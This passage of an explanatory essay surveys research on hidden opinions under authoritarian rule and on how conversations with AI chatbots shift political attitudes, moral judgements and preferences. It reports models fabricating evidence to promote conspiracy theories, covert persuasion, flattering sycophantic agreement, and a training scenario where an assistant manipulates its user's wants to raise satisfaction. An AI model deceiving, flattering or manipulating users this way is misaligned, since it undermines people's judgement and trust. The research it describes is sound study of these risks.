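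Artificial deflation could explain much of the fall in support. The Chinese lists consisted of statements rather than names, and when Frye and colleagues tried lists of statements in Russia, Castro's estimated support fell by 31 points. But deflation lowers estimates, so it cannot explain why more people admitted to fear. Careless answering could explain both results. People who pick a number at random will average 1.5 on a list of three and 2 on a list of four, and the difference of 0.5 would be misread as 50 per cent agreement with the added statement, whatever it was. However, more than half of the respondents would have had to answer at random to bring Xi's support down to 70 per cent. It is therefore reasonable to conclude that a substantial number of Chinese people hide their opinions, but not to say exactly how many. Even on the lower estimates, most respondents support Xi.

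### Defending an order that does one harm

Some people may hide their discontent even from themselves. Michael Rosen, in *On Voluntary Servitude and the Theory of Ideology*, quotes the psychoanalyst Wilhelm Reich, who thought we need to explain why most hungry people don't steal, rather than why some do. In 1994 the psychologists John Jost and Mahzarin Banaji proposed an answer called system justification theory. It holds that people want to believe the society they depend on is fair, because thinking otherwise is distressing. In its strongest form, the theory predicts that the worst-off will defend the system most, since they have the most distress to relieve.

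Jost and colleagues tested this in 2003 with five American surveys. Poorer respondents were more likely than richer ones to say that large differences in pay are necessary to make people work hard. Poorer Latinos trusted government officials more than richer Latinos did. These people were answering anonymous surveys in a democracy, so fear is an unlikely explanation.

The pattern did not hold up in larger samples. In *Do the Disadvantaged Legitimize the Social System?* (2013), Mark Brandt used surveys of about 150,000 people in the United States and many other countries. On average, low-status groups saw their societies as no more legitimate than high-status groups did, and often as less so. Experiments by Kris-Stella Trump and Ariel White, published in 2018, found that telling Americans about high inequality did not make them more inclined to defend the system, as the theory suggests it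 should. Defenders of the theory reply that it requires the worst-off to be the system's strongest supporters only under certain conditions, which is a more cautious claim and harder to refute.

Brandt's results are strong evidence against the prediction about the worst-off, but many disadvantaged people may still sincerely defend the system, even if they do so less than the rich. Chuma Owuamalam, Mark Rubin and Russell Spears think such people may simply expect their group to do better, which is similar to Scott's condition about the prospect of rising. Even if Jost and Banaji are right about the motive, people would be comforting themselves, like the fox who scorns the grapes. Sidanius and Pratto (2012) give dominant groups a more active part. In *Let's Both Agree That You're Really Stupid*, they argue that these groups keep their position by force or by controlling ideology, and are better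 off using ideology.

### What silence can show

How much an observer can learn from silence depends on how risky or difficult it is to speak. Imagine a town of 100 workers, half of them content and half not. Contented workers never complain. If complaining can get a worker fired, perhaps 45 of the 50 discontented workers will also keep quiet, so 50 of the 95 silent workers, or 53 per cent, are content. An observer who learns that a worker is silent has learned almost nothing about whether he is content, because the chance was already 50 per cent. If complaining is safe and easy, and only 10 of the discontented workers keep quiet, 50 of the 60 silent workers, or 83 per cent, are content. Gary, where one company dominated employment, was probably closer to the first case.

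Silence is therefore good evidence of contentment only where people could easily have spoken. Where they could not, researchers need to hear them in private, as Scott did, or see what they do when the danger passes. If a person kept quiet out of fear, she was under the kind of power Dahl described, and explaining her silence does not require a theory of shaped wants. If she was sincerely content, researchers still need to find out how she became so, by comparing her with similar people whom the suspected influence did not reach.

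People who only pretend to support a leader make him look popular, which can lead others to support him sincerely. In experiments within four Russian surveys, researchers varied what they told respondents about Putin's popularity, and this changed how much respondents supported him. List experiments indicated that the change was sincere.

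## How conversation with an AI changes political attitudes

In those Russian surveys, telling people one fact about other people's opinions changed their support for a leader. A chatbot can supply dozens of facts in a few minutes and answer objections as they come up. To measure how this affects political attitudes, researchers randomly assign some people to talk to a persuasive chatbot and others not to. The second group provides the baseline that was missing in Gary.

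### Packing a conversation with facts

For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) instructed 19 language models to argue for particular positions on 707 political issues in Britain. More than 42,000 people took part, according to Simon (2026) in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model for about nine minutes on average, and then rated the statement again.

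On average across versions of the experiment, people who had a persuasive conversation ended up 9.4 points more favourable to the position argued for than people who did not. Talking with a model moved people 41 to 52 per cent further than reading a 200-word message by the same model. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of the conversation's effect remained.

Larger models were more persuasive, but size mattered less than many people had expected. A tenfold increase in training computation was associated with about 1.6 more points of persuasion. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, released seven months apart and apparently equal in size, differed by 3.5 points. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute this difference to changes in post-training.

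They also did their own post-training. They trained a second model on about 56,000 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would change someone's mind. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and the system sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This made openly available models 2.3 points more persuasive, and it made one small enough to run on a laptop about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Models that companies had already post-trained heavily gained only 0.6 points.

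Personalization had little effect. Some models received the participant's starting opinion and written reasons for it, and others were trained on data that also included age, gender, party and similar details. The average gain was 0.43 points, and no method added more than one point. Personal details may add little because participants express their views during the conversation and the model can respond to them. The result concerns only arguments within a single conversation, and personal data may be more useful for deciding what people see in the first place.

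The instructions mattered more. Each model received one of eight strategies, and the most persuasive was to provide facts and evidence. It moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Some strategies drawn from psychology did worse than that basic instruction, including moral reframing, which puts an argument in terms of the listener's own values.

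Hackenburg and colleagues concluded that persuasion depends mainly on information density, the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation. Across the eight strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 more points of persuasion. Differences in density accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in effects across all the versions they tested. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026) describes an experiment that fits this conclusion. A chatbot presented identical facts in several styles, including one that used reflective questions to help people convince themselves. People's views moved by roughly 2.5 to 4 points, and the results contradicted established theories about which styles should work.

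The extra facts were less reliable. Over the whole study, 81 per cent of claims were accurate, but the newer GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78 per cent under other instructions to 62 per cent when it was told to concentrate on information. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a chatbot combining all the most effective features would move people by 15.9 points and that about 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate.

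The false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make facts up, it made slightly more false claims but persuaded people no better. The false claims probably appear because a model that has to produce many facts runs short of true ones and makes up the rest.

### Chatbots against debaters and canvassers

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared chatbots with expert human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations involving 6,923 participants. The participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The human persuaders included four world champions of competitive debating and canvassers from a British fundraising firm, half of whom had held around 10,000 or more conversations in their careers. The best performers could win £1,000.

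| Persuader | Preparation | Shift in attitudes, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | About three hours of practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | About eight hours of paid research, plus practice | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | A further eight hours with the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 |
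| AI | Instructions to provide information | about 13 |

The debaters had even chosen the issues. During coaching, they could see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person and what the AI would have said at any point. They then made 54 per cent more factual claims, but their results improved too little to distinguish from chance. Of the participants who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human.

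The AI wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore ran a version that held the AI to the debaters' average length and speed. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of factual claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

This is the best evidence that the volume of information gives AI its advantage, although the restriction changed several things at once. Slow, short messages also give a reader more time to think of objections. But the number of claims predicted success among the human persuaders too, and was a better predictor than the number of words. Participants were poor at noticing false claims. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether they thought their partner had made things up.

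The AI was also better at raising money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for years. Talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by about 7 pence compared with a conversation about something else, and talking to the AI raised it by 21 pence.

These effects mostly faded. In September 2026 the researchers questioned the participants again, between five and ten months after they had discussed the political issues. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The researchers detected no lasting effect on donations. A temporary change in attitudes would still matter if the conversation took place the day before an election.

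### Elections in three countries

People who have already picked a candidate should be harder to persuade than people rating a policy. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) describes experiments that David Rand, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues ran during the 2024 US presidential campaign and repeated in other countries. They randomly chose which candidate the chatbot would promote to each participant.

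AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* describes a study of more than 2,000 Americans. After about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris, likely Trump voters had moved 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. Smithsonian magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs* reports larger shifts, of about ten points, for the Canadian and Polish elections of 2025. A conversation about an American ballot measure on psychedelic drugs moved people by 10 to 14 points.

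A similar difference appeared in the New Haven deliberative poll, where discussion mattered most on the less familiar topic. Americans had been hearing about Donald Trump for years, but few had thought much about psychedelics. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that even where the chatbots changed how people felt about a candidate, they seldom changed how people planned to vote.

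Facts were again important. According to PsyPost, the effect fell by more than half when the chatbots could not use facts and evidence, and about a third of the original shift remained weeks later. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) also found, in two experiments with 19,145 people, that seven leading models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least.

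In all these experiments, the model had instructions to take a particular side. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models that had such instructions with models that only gave information, with whatever political lean they had by default. The instructed models changed people's minds, while the others had no detectable effect. The estimate for the latter was precise enough to rule out even the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would be worth noticing. A slight political lean in ordinary answers therefore seems to matter much less than a deliberate attempt to persuade, at least over a short conversation.

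### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

If facts persuade people, the truth might have an advantage, because more facts support it. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this with 3,996 Americans in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model then argued for or against it. The first three studies used a version of GPT-4o.

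| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 points | −12.1 points |
| Standard | +11.9 points | −12.9 points |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 points | −11.0 points |

When the model was allowed to lie, it was on average about as persuasive when arguing for conspiracy theories as when arguing against them. The standard version, with OpenAI's safeguards, promoted them almost as readily and effectively as the version without safeguards. But a simple instruction to be accurate made the model about two-thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories and left it roughly as effective at arguing against them.

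Part of the reduction came from the roughly 15 per cent of conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory as instructed, often because it began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against it. In the other conversations, it still had almost two-thirds of the standard version's effect while saying mostly true things. It selected suggestive facts and left out the context that would have explained them, so someone checking each sentence separately would have found little to object to.

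This helps explain why requiring accuracy seemed to make AI less persuasive in the 2025 experiments. The requirement does little to weaken the case for a position with plenty of evidence and more to weaken the case for one without it, although selective use of true facts can make up for some of the loss.

The people whom the AI had misled were quite happy with it, but their satisfaction depended on not knowing what it was doing. Compared with people who had heard the case against the theory, they rated the AI's arguments as stronger and found it more collaborative, and their trust in AI increased more. When a second conversation corrected the false claims, belief in the theory fell below its starting level.

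In a fourth study, Costello and colleagues tried newer models and gave them explicit permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theories by between 16 and 23 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory whatever its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points among people it was told to convince. Developers can evidently build a capable model that resists this use, but most of these companies had not done so.

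Participants also wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. The share who would post in favour of a theory fell by 24 percentage points after they heard the case against it, but rose by no more than 9 points with any model after they heard the case for it. None of the increases was statistically significant. People who had become more inclined to believe a theory were apparently still reluctant to say so in public. If that holds for real posts, new believers would be slow to convert others, but outsiders would also find it harder to notice how many people had come to believe the theory.

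### Eight weeks of hidden argument

In all these experiments, researchers assigned people to discuss a subject and hoped to change their minds about it. People usually open a chatbot for help with something like an email or a recipe. Kalla (2026) studied something closer to ordinary use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. He randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three arms and followed them for eight weeks.

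Participants in the first arm used a chatbot built for the experiment. Whenever a certain economic policy came up naturally, the chatbot argued against the participant's existing view of it without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. Participants in the second arm used an unmodified chatbot as the baseline. Those in the third arm also used an unmodified chatbot, then had a single conversation with an AI that openly tried to change their minds.

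A chatbot's hidden arguments moved users' attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations over eight weeks, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36. These shifts correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

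The dose differed greatly between these two arms. Everyone assigned to the open conversation was supposed to have a discussion of the policy. In the hidden arm, someone who used the chatbot every day but never mentioned anything related to the policy would have received no persuasion at all. The average for the arm combines people who met the argument with people who did not:

average effect = share who met the argument × average effect on those who did

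If one in ten participants had encountered the argument, and it had moved each of them by 0.36 standard deviations, the average effect across all participants would have been 0.036, almost exactly what Kalla found. The average could also be the same if most participants encountered the argument and it hardly moved them. In the first case, hidden persuasion would be powerful but opportunities for it would be rare, and in the second it would be weak. The overall result doesn't distinguish between these cases, but it does measure the average effect of a chatbot that waits for the subject to come up.

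Timing may also explain some of the gap. The effect of a hidden argument in the second week had time to fade before the study ended, whereas the open conversation came after the period of ordinary use. The 2026 experiments with debaters show how much of an effect can disappear over several months.

A chatbot would have had more opportunities to persuade if it had steered conversations towards the policy, or if it had argued about something its users ask about constantly, such as their health or work. Kalla's result covers neither case. It also concerns one economic policy over two months, so it does not show what years of use would do, or whether a chatbot could change people's values and tastes without arguing about them. Still, it is the most realistic test so far of a chatbot with a concealed political aim, and the effect was very small.

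### Whether people would listen outside a study

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. Laboratory studies pay people to receive the message.

Few people will talk politics with an AI without being paid. 虎嗅网's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a news feature in *Science*, reports that only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to do so. Campaigns in the 2026 American midterm elections had similar difficulty getting voters to engage. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes chatbots that texted voters using campaign-approved material and could hold thousands of conversations a day. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, cites one campaign in which 1.7 per cent of the voters contacted replied. If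 the chatbot had moved everyone who replied by 13 points, as in the experiments with debaters, the average shift among all the voters contacted would have been 0.017 × 13, or about 0.2 points.

Tadepalli argues more broadly that AI persuasion has had hardly any visible effect on politics. Republicans paid for about 90 per cent of the AI-generated advertising in the midterms, yet polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations that used its models covered five operations, none of which had reached a substantial audience. The low reply rate is persuasive evidence. The election result is weaker evidence, since polls can be wrong for many reasons and AI-generated advertisements are one-way messages with little in common with the conversations researchers tested.

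Another reason for caution is that volunteers may be unusually open to persuasion. In the 2026 experiments, AI was more persuasive than humans in 45 of the 49 groups of participants that Hackenburg and colleagues examined, which gives some reassurance. But everyone in those groups had agreed to take part, and people who would refuse a political conversation may also have firmer views.

Outside a study, people also hear opposing arguments. The corrections in the conspiracy experiments show that a second conversation can undo the first, and *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that even a brief warning gives some protection. However, *Just the Facts* (2026) found that telling people an AI would try to change their minds did not detectably weaken its effect on their belief in conspiracy theories. Perhaps understanding how AI persuades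 helps people resist more than only knowing that it will try. Opposing arguments also protect people less if the companies that supply the best models decide which positions those models will argue for.

Those who take the risk more seriously reply that AI can change more than survey attitudes. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also found sizable effects on political behaviour. Persuasion by chatbot may also be cheaper. Simon reports that Chen and colleagues estimated its cost at $48 to $75 per voter persuaded, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning. The saving is much smaller than the low cost of generating text would suggest, because getting someone's attention remains expensive.

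The strongest reply is that a company wanting to influence people would not need to persuade them to start talking to a chatbot, because hundreds of millions already use general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes to ask about politics. The hidden arm of Kalla's experiment roughly matched this situation, and the shift there was about one percentage point. The chatbot argued against each person's existing view, so people moved in opposite directions. If a company pushed everyone the same way, and half of all voters used its chatbot, a shift of that size would add about half a point to one side, which would decide only the occasional very close vote.

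### Open argument and concealed aims

Most of these designs are nearer to open argument than to Lukes's third dimension of power. Participants knew they were discussing a political question and could reject what they heard. The result in *Just the Facts* suggests that the conversations do not depend on concealment to work. They also seem to work mainly by changing people's factual beliefs, so it is unclear whether anyone's values changed.

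But nobody can check 37 factual claims in 15 minutes. When the claims are false, or true but chosen to mislead, the conversation is manipulation even though it looks like a debate. The conspiracy experiments come closest to what Lukes called the power to mislead, and participants were satisfied with the AI that had misled them.

The hidden arm of Kalla's study resembles third-dimensional power in a different way, because participants had no reason to think anyone was trying to change their views and so had nothing to object to. But it lacks an important part of Lukes's 1974 definition. The chatbot opposed whatever each person thought, so it didn't consistently serve anyone's interests, and nothing in the design shows that people who changed their minds were worse off for it.

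The hidden chatbot also moved attitudes much less than the Chinese textbooks did. Students had to learn the textbooks for an exam, whereas Kalla's participants met the argument only if they brought up the subject.

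## How AI shifts values and tastes without arguing for them

A chatbot may change what people want, what they value or whom they turn to without arguing for the change. This could happen when they ask it to finish a sentence, help them think about a job offer or comfort them after a quarrel. Experiments on these effects are newer and mostly smaller than those on political persuasion.

### Finishing people's sentences

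Gmail and Google Docs already suggest how to continue a sentence. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant that the researchers had set to favour one answer. These participants' posts leaned towards that answer, and so did their responses to a survey afterwards.

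*Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 2,582 people. Biased suggestions that appeared as people wrote changed their attitudes more than the same content shown as fixed text, so the information in the suggestions was not the only cause. A likely reason is that people infer their opinions partly from their own behaviour. Someone who accepts a suggested half-sentence against the death penalty may then conclude that they oppose it.

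Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* lists the death penalty, standardized testing and voting by felons among the subjects. Most participants noticed neither the bias nor its effect on them. The researchers warned some people beforehand and others afterwards, but co-author Mor Naaman told Scientific American that "nothing helped". A brief lesson about AI did give some protection in the earlier experiments on political persuasion. People may find it easier to resist an opponent's arguments than words that have become part of their own text.

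These experiments measured opinions on particular issues, and opinions can change because of new beliefs as well as new values. Other researchers have measured values more directly.

### A thinking partner that names no values

In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 American adults to advise strangers on three real dilemmas from Reddit, each of which set a person's own ambitions against obligations to others. In one, somebody had to choose between a better-paid job in another city and staying where their partner wanted to live. In another, a young man who helped support his family and care for a disabled sibling had signed a lease two hours away.

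Participants wrote their advice on the first dilemma without help. Before advising on the second, 150 of them discussed it for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The researchers had instructed each model to act as a "thinking partner" that helped people reason but never recommended an action or promoted a value. The other 50, the control group, read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations on the same screen. Everyone then advised on the third dilemma without AI.

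After each dilemma, participants completed a third of a standard values questionnaire. It describes 57 people in a sentence or so each, and respondents say how much each one resembles them, from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). The descriptions fall mainly into four groups:

- openness to change, which includes independence and novelty
- self-enhancement, which includes success and power
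- conservation, which includes security and tradition
- self-transcendence, which is mostly concern for others

Some people give high marks to everything, so the researchers subtracted each person's average mark from their scores. They then combined the four scores, weighting each by its number of descriptions:

personal focus = (4 × openness + 3 × self-enhancement) ÷ 7 − (5 × conservation + 5 × self-transcendence) ÷ 10

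A score of zero means a person gives personal and social values equal weight. To estimate the effect of the conversation, Rahman and colleagues subtracted the control group's change from the change in each chatbot group, as economists did for the Chinese textbooks. Personal focus rose by 0.43 points with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini, or between 0.37 and 0.51 standard deviations. After the third dilemma, the differences from the control group were close to zero.

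Nearly all of the rise came from self-enhancement. Participants' unadjusted scores for concern for others changed little, so they had become more favourable to ambition without caring much less about others.

The shift was about as large as those in earlier experiments designed to change people's values. It would matter most to people who make a decision during the conversation or just after it. The cause is uncertain. Rahman and colleagues suspect that the models pass on the individualistic values of the Western populations they resemble. But a long discussion with anyone about a stranger's career might draw attention to what the stranger stands to gain. The experiment leaves this possibility open, because the conversations took several minutes longer than reading the summary and no group talked to a human thinking partner.

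### Moral judgements that stayed changed

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) instructed a chatbot to shift people's moral judgments in a particular direction. They recruited 54 people at the University of Hong Kong and analysed results from 53. Participants rated eight acts from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). The acts included a manager promoting a relative who performs badly and a teacher hitting a pupil's hand with a ruler for falling asleep.

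After rating each act, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes. For four of the acts, it tried to change the rating, mostly by asking questions and drawing comparisons. It encouraged leniency if the first rating was above 5 and strictness if it was below 5. For the other four acts, it talked about something unrelated, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs.

Ratings of the acts it excused fell from an average of 7.5 to 7.0 immediately afterwards, and were 6.8 two weeks later. Ratings of the acts it condemned rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then 4.7, although this figure comes from only 26 people. Average ratings hardly changed after the unrelated conversations.

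The chatbot pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, or in a random direction if the first rating was exactly 5. Extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle anyway when people answer again, so Teng and colleagues looked separately at the high and low ratings that the chatbot had left alone. These did not drift over five minutes, which makes the immediate effect convincing. Over two weeks, however, the high ones fell too, so part of the lasting leniency would probably have appeared without the chatbot.

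It is also doubtful that people's moral values changed. The chatbot had instructions to bring up matters such as the pressure a wrongdoer was under and whether the harm could be undone. A participant who starts to imagine the manager under pressure from his family may judge him less harshly while disapproving of nepotism as much as before. Opinions about how much punishment the wrongdoers deserved changed little and inconsistently.

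### Choosing whom to confide in

In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), Shi, Fang and colleagues studied an everyday preference, whether to discuss one's troubles with a person or an AI. In two experiments, participants recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other for a five-minute text conversation. Afterwards, 70.1 per cent of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI over a human stranger next time, compared with 45.5 per cent of those who had talked to a person.

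Most participants had preferred AI from the start, so this result is weaker evidence of a pull towards AI than it looks. Among those who went on to talk to the AI, 68 per cent had chosen it beforehand, and that share rose by only about 2 points. Among those who talked to a person, 62 per cent had wanted the AI, and that share fell by about 17 points. The questions before and after differed slightly in wording, but most of the final gap between the two groups seems to come from people who talked to a human listener and thought better of human listeners as a result.

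A 28-day study that Shi and colleagues ran with OpenAI gives stronger evidence of a shift towards AI. The 981 people in the analysis used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers assigned them to discuss personal matters, non-personal matters or anything they liked. At the start and end of the study, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues, and they could name both AI and humans.

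| Assigned topic | Would choose AI, first day | Would choose AI, last day | Would choose a human, first day | Would choose a human, last day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Anything | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

Across all three groups, the share choosing AI rose from 25.4 to 31.9 per cent and the share choosing a human fell from 82.1 to 76.5 per cent. The non-personal group used the same chatbot for just as many days and hardly changed, so the shift depended on the kind of conversation rather than on growing used to the technology.

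The groups already differed on the first day, which random assignment should mostly prevent. Only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled reached the final analysis, and different sorts of people may have dropped out of each group. Shi and colleagues adjusted for initial preferences and still found a clear shift towards AI in the personal and open-ended groups, and a shift away from humans in the personal group. But they measured what participants said they would do and did not track whom participants confided in.

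### Weeks of agreement

Chatbots often agree with their users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy. Training can encourage this tendency, called sycophancy, because people like agreeable answers. According to *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, Myra Cheng and colleagues found in 2026 that even one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made people less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it, and increased their trust in the AI.

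Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Most of them had 12 conversations about personal problems with a version of GPT-4o that either supported whatever they thought or stayed neutral. Users of the agreeable version were 0.19 standard deviations more inclined than users of the neutral one to seek advice from their AI relative to close friends and family. They were also less satisfied with their social lives, rating them 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, but they did not spend less time with other people.

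These differences are small, and the conversations were about questionable actions, such as ending a friendship, where agreement was likely to do the most harm. But Ibrahim and colleagues plausibly suggest that users of the agreeable AI were comparing their friends with a chatbot that made them feel understood without effort. Users of the neutral AI felt distinctly better understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot. Among users of the agreeable AI, this advantage had almost disappeared.

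In a separate experiment, 500 people tried an agreeable, a neutral and a challenging version without labels, and 54.6 per cent wanted to continue with the agreeable one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice.

Personalization has had less effect than many people feared. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships on five consecutive days. One version remembered earlier conversations, another knew the user's answers to a long questionnaire, and a third knew nothing about the user. People felt closer to the chatbot each day, but equally so with all three versions. After the five days, people who used the version that remembered conversations or the one that knew nothing about them were less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances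 and experts for advice. The study had no comparison group without a chatbot, so answering questions about relationships for five days might have had the same effect.

### Intention, awareness and duration

| Study | Did the researchers aim for this change? | Did people notice? | How long did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | Yes | Most did not | Still present just after writing |
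| Rahman and colleagues | No | Unclear; their ratings of the AI did not predict the shift | Gone by the next task |
| Teng and colleagues | Yes | Unclear; they found both chatbots equally convincing | Two weeks, perhaps in part |
| Shi and colleagues, 28-day study | No | Not tested | Present on the last day |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Only agreement with the user | They could tell that the AI was validating | Throughout three weeks of use |

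A change can evidently occur without anyone intending it. It is harder to say whether intended changes last longer. The value shift disappeared within minutes, while the moral judgements seem to have lasted, but the two results are hard to compare. Participants in Hong Kong rated the same eight acts again, whereas Rahman and colleagues used a new dilemma and new questions each time. The two longer studies took their final measurements while people were still using the chatbots or had only just stopped, so their preferences might have returned to normal a month later. Outside a study, however, someone who has come to prefer confiding in an AI has little reason to stop.

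The evidence that people do not notice the influence is good only for writing assistants. Teng and colleagues infer that participants did not notice because they found the persuasive chatbot no less likeable or convincing than the one that talked about pets. But a person can like a chatbot and still notice which view it favours. People may also notice how a chatbot behaves without noticing how it affects them. For example, someone may know that an AI always agrees with them but not connect this with feeling less satisfied after dinner with friends.

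### Discovering a taste or acquiring one

A man who orders an unfamiliar dish and enjoys it has learned something about the dish, but his tastes may not have changed. If another man finds the dish unpleasant but comes to crave it after eating it every day for a month, his tastes have changed. Both men would give the same survey answers afterwards, so to tell them apart a researcher has to know what each expected, how much he enjoyed the dish and how his desire for it changed over time.

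Much of what Shi and colleagues observed in their short experiments fits the first case. Participants who talked to the AI found it more supportive than they had expected, by about one point on a seven-point scale. Those who had at first wanted a human listener ended up rating the AI's support as highly as the others had at the start. They resemble the Beijing students who discovered that foreign news was worth reading. The 28-day study compares only the first and last days, so it can't show whether people made a similar discovery in the first week or gradually acquired a taste for the AI's support.

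The people who preferred the agreeable AI had tried the alternatives, so they knew which one they enjoyed. But nobody had told them that it would agree with almost anything. Those who used the agreeable AI for three weeks had lower social satisfaction, which is also ambiguous. Some may have realised that their friends listened badly, while others may have started to expect more agreement than a good friend should give.

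The temporary rise in personal focus is unlikely to reflect something people discovered about themselves. If they had learned from the conversations that ambition mattered more to them than they had thought, they should still have known it a few minutes later, when they answered the next part of the questionnaire.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, came closest to separating the two cases, because they measured enjoyment and attachment repeatedly. They found a pattern in a language model's internal calculations that corresponded to seeking a relationship with the user, through behaviour such as humour, simulated emotion and claims of personal experience. They made five versions of the model, ranging from cold and formal to very friendly, by adding or subtracting this pattern in different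 amounts. About 2,000 British adults talked to one of these versions every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,500 had a single conversation and answered the final questions a month later.

At first, people rated the friendly versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth conversation the difference had fallen to 4 points. Yet people's sadness when conversations ended grew over the month, and faster with the friendly versions. These versions also made people more likely to say they would seek AI companionship in future. The model's memory of earlier conversations made no difference to how much people liked it, in line with the results of Akbulut and colleagues.

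If people had only been learning how much they liked the friendly AI, their desire for it should have weakened as their enjoyment did. Usefulness doesn't explain the difference either, because they rated the friendly versions as no more helpful than the cold ones. Four weeks of conversation also did not detectably improve their emotional or social health. This is the best evidence so far that using a chatbot can create a desire for it as well as reveal one. It isn't conclusive, because most of the increase in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. Some may have been sorry to say goodbye without wanting the conversations more than before.

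## How training can reward an AI for changing its user

The researchers in that experiment made chatbots friendlier on purpose, but developers can also produce such behaviour without intending to. Much post-training is reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system towards behaviour that scores well. If the score is the user's satisfaction over a long period, a system can raise it by giving users more of what they want or by changing them so that they are easier to satisfy.

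*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The developers have trained the assistant to maximize her future satisfaction. Soothing her worries about health would satisfy her more than years of encouragement to eat well, so the assistant scores best by soothing them and ordering her fast food. Alice ends up truly satisfied, although this outcome would have horrified her at the start. The assistant can learn to do this without planning to manipulate her, because training reinforces whatever behavior scores well.

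### A reward that depends on the user's state of mind

Researchers usually describe reinforcement learning with a model called a Markov decision process. It has four parts:

- a state, s, which is the situation the system faces
- an action, a, which is what the system does
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of each possible next state
- a reward function, R, which gives each step a score

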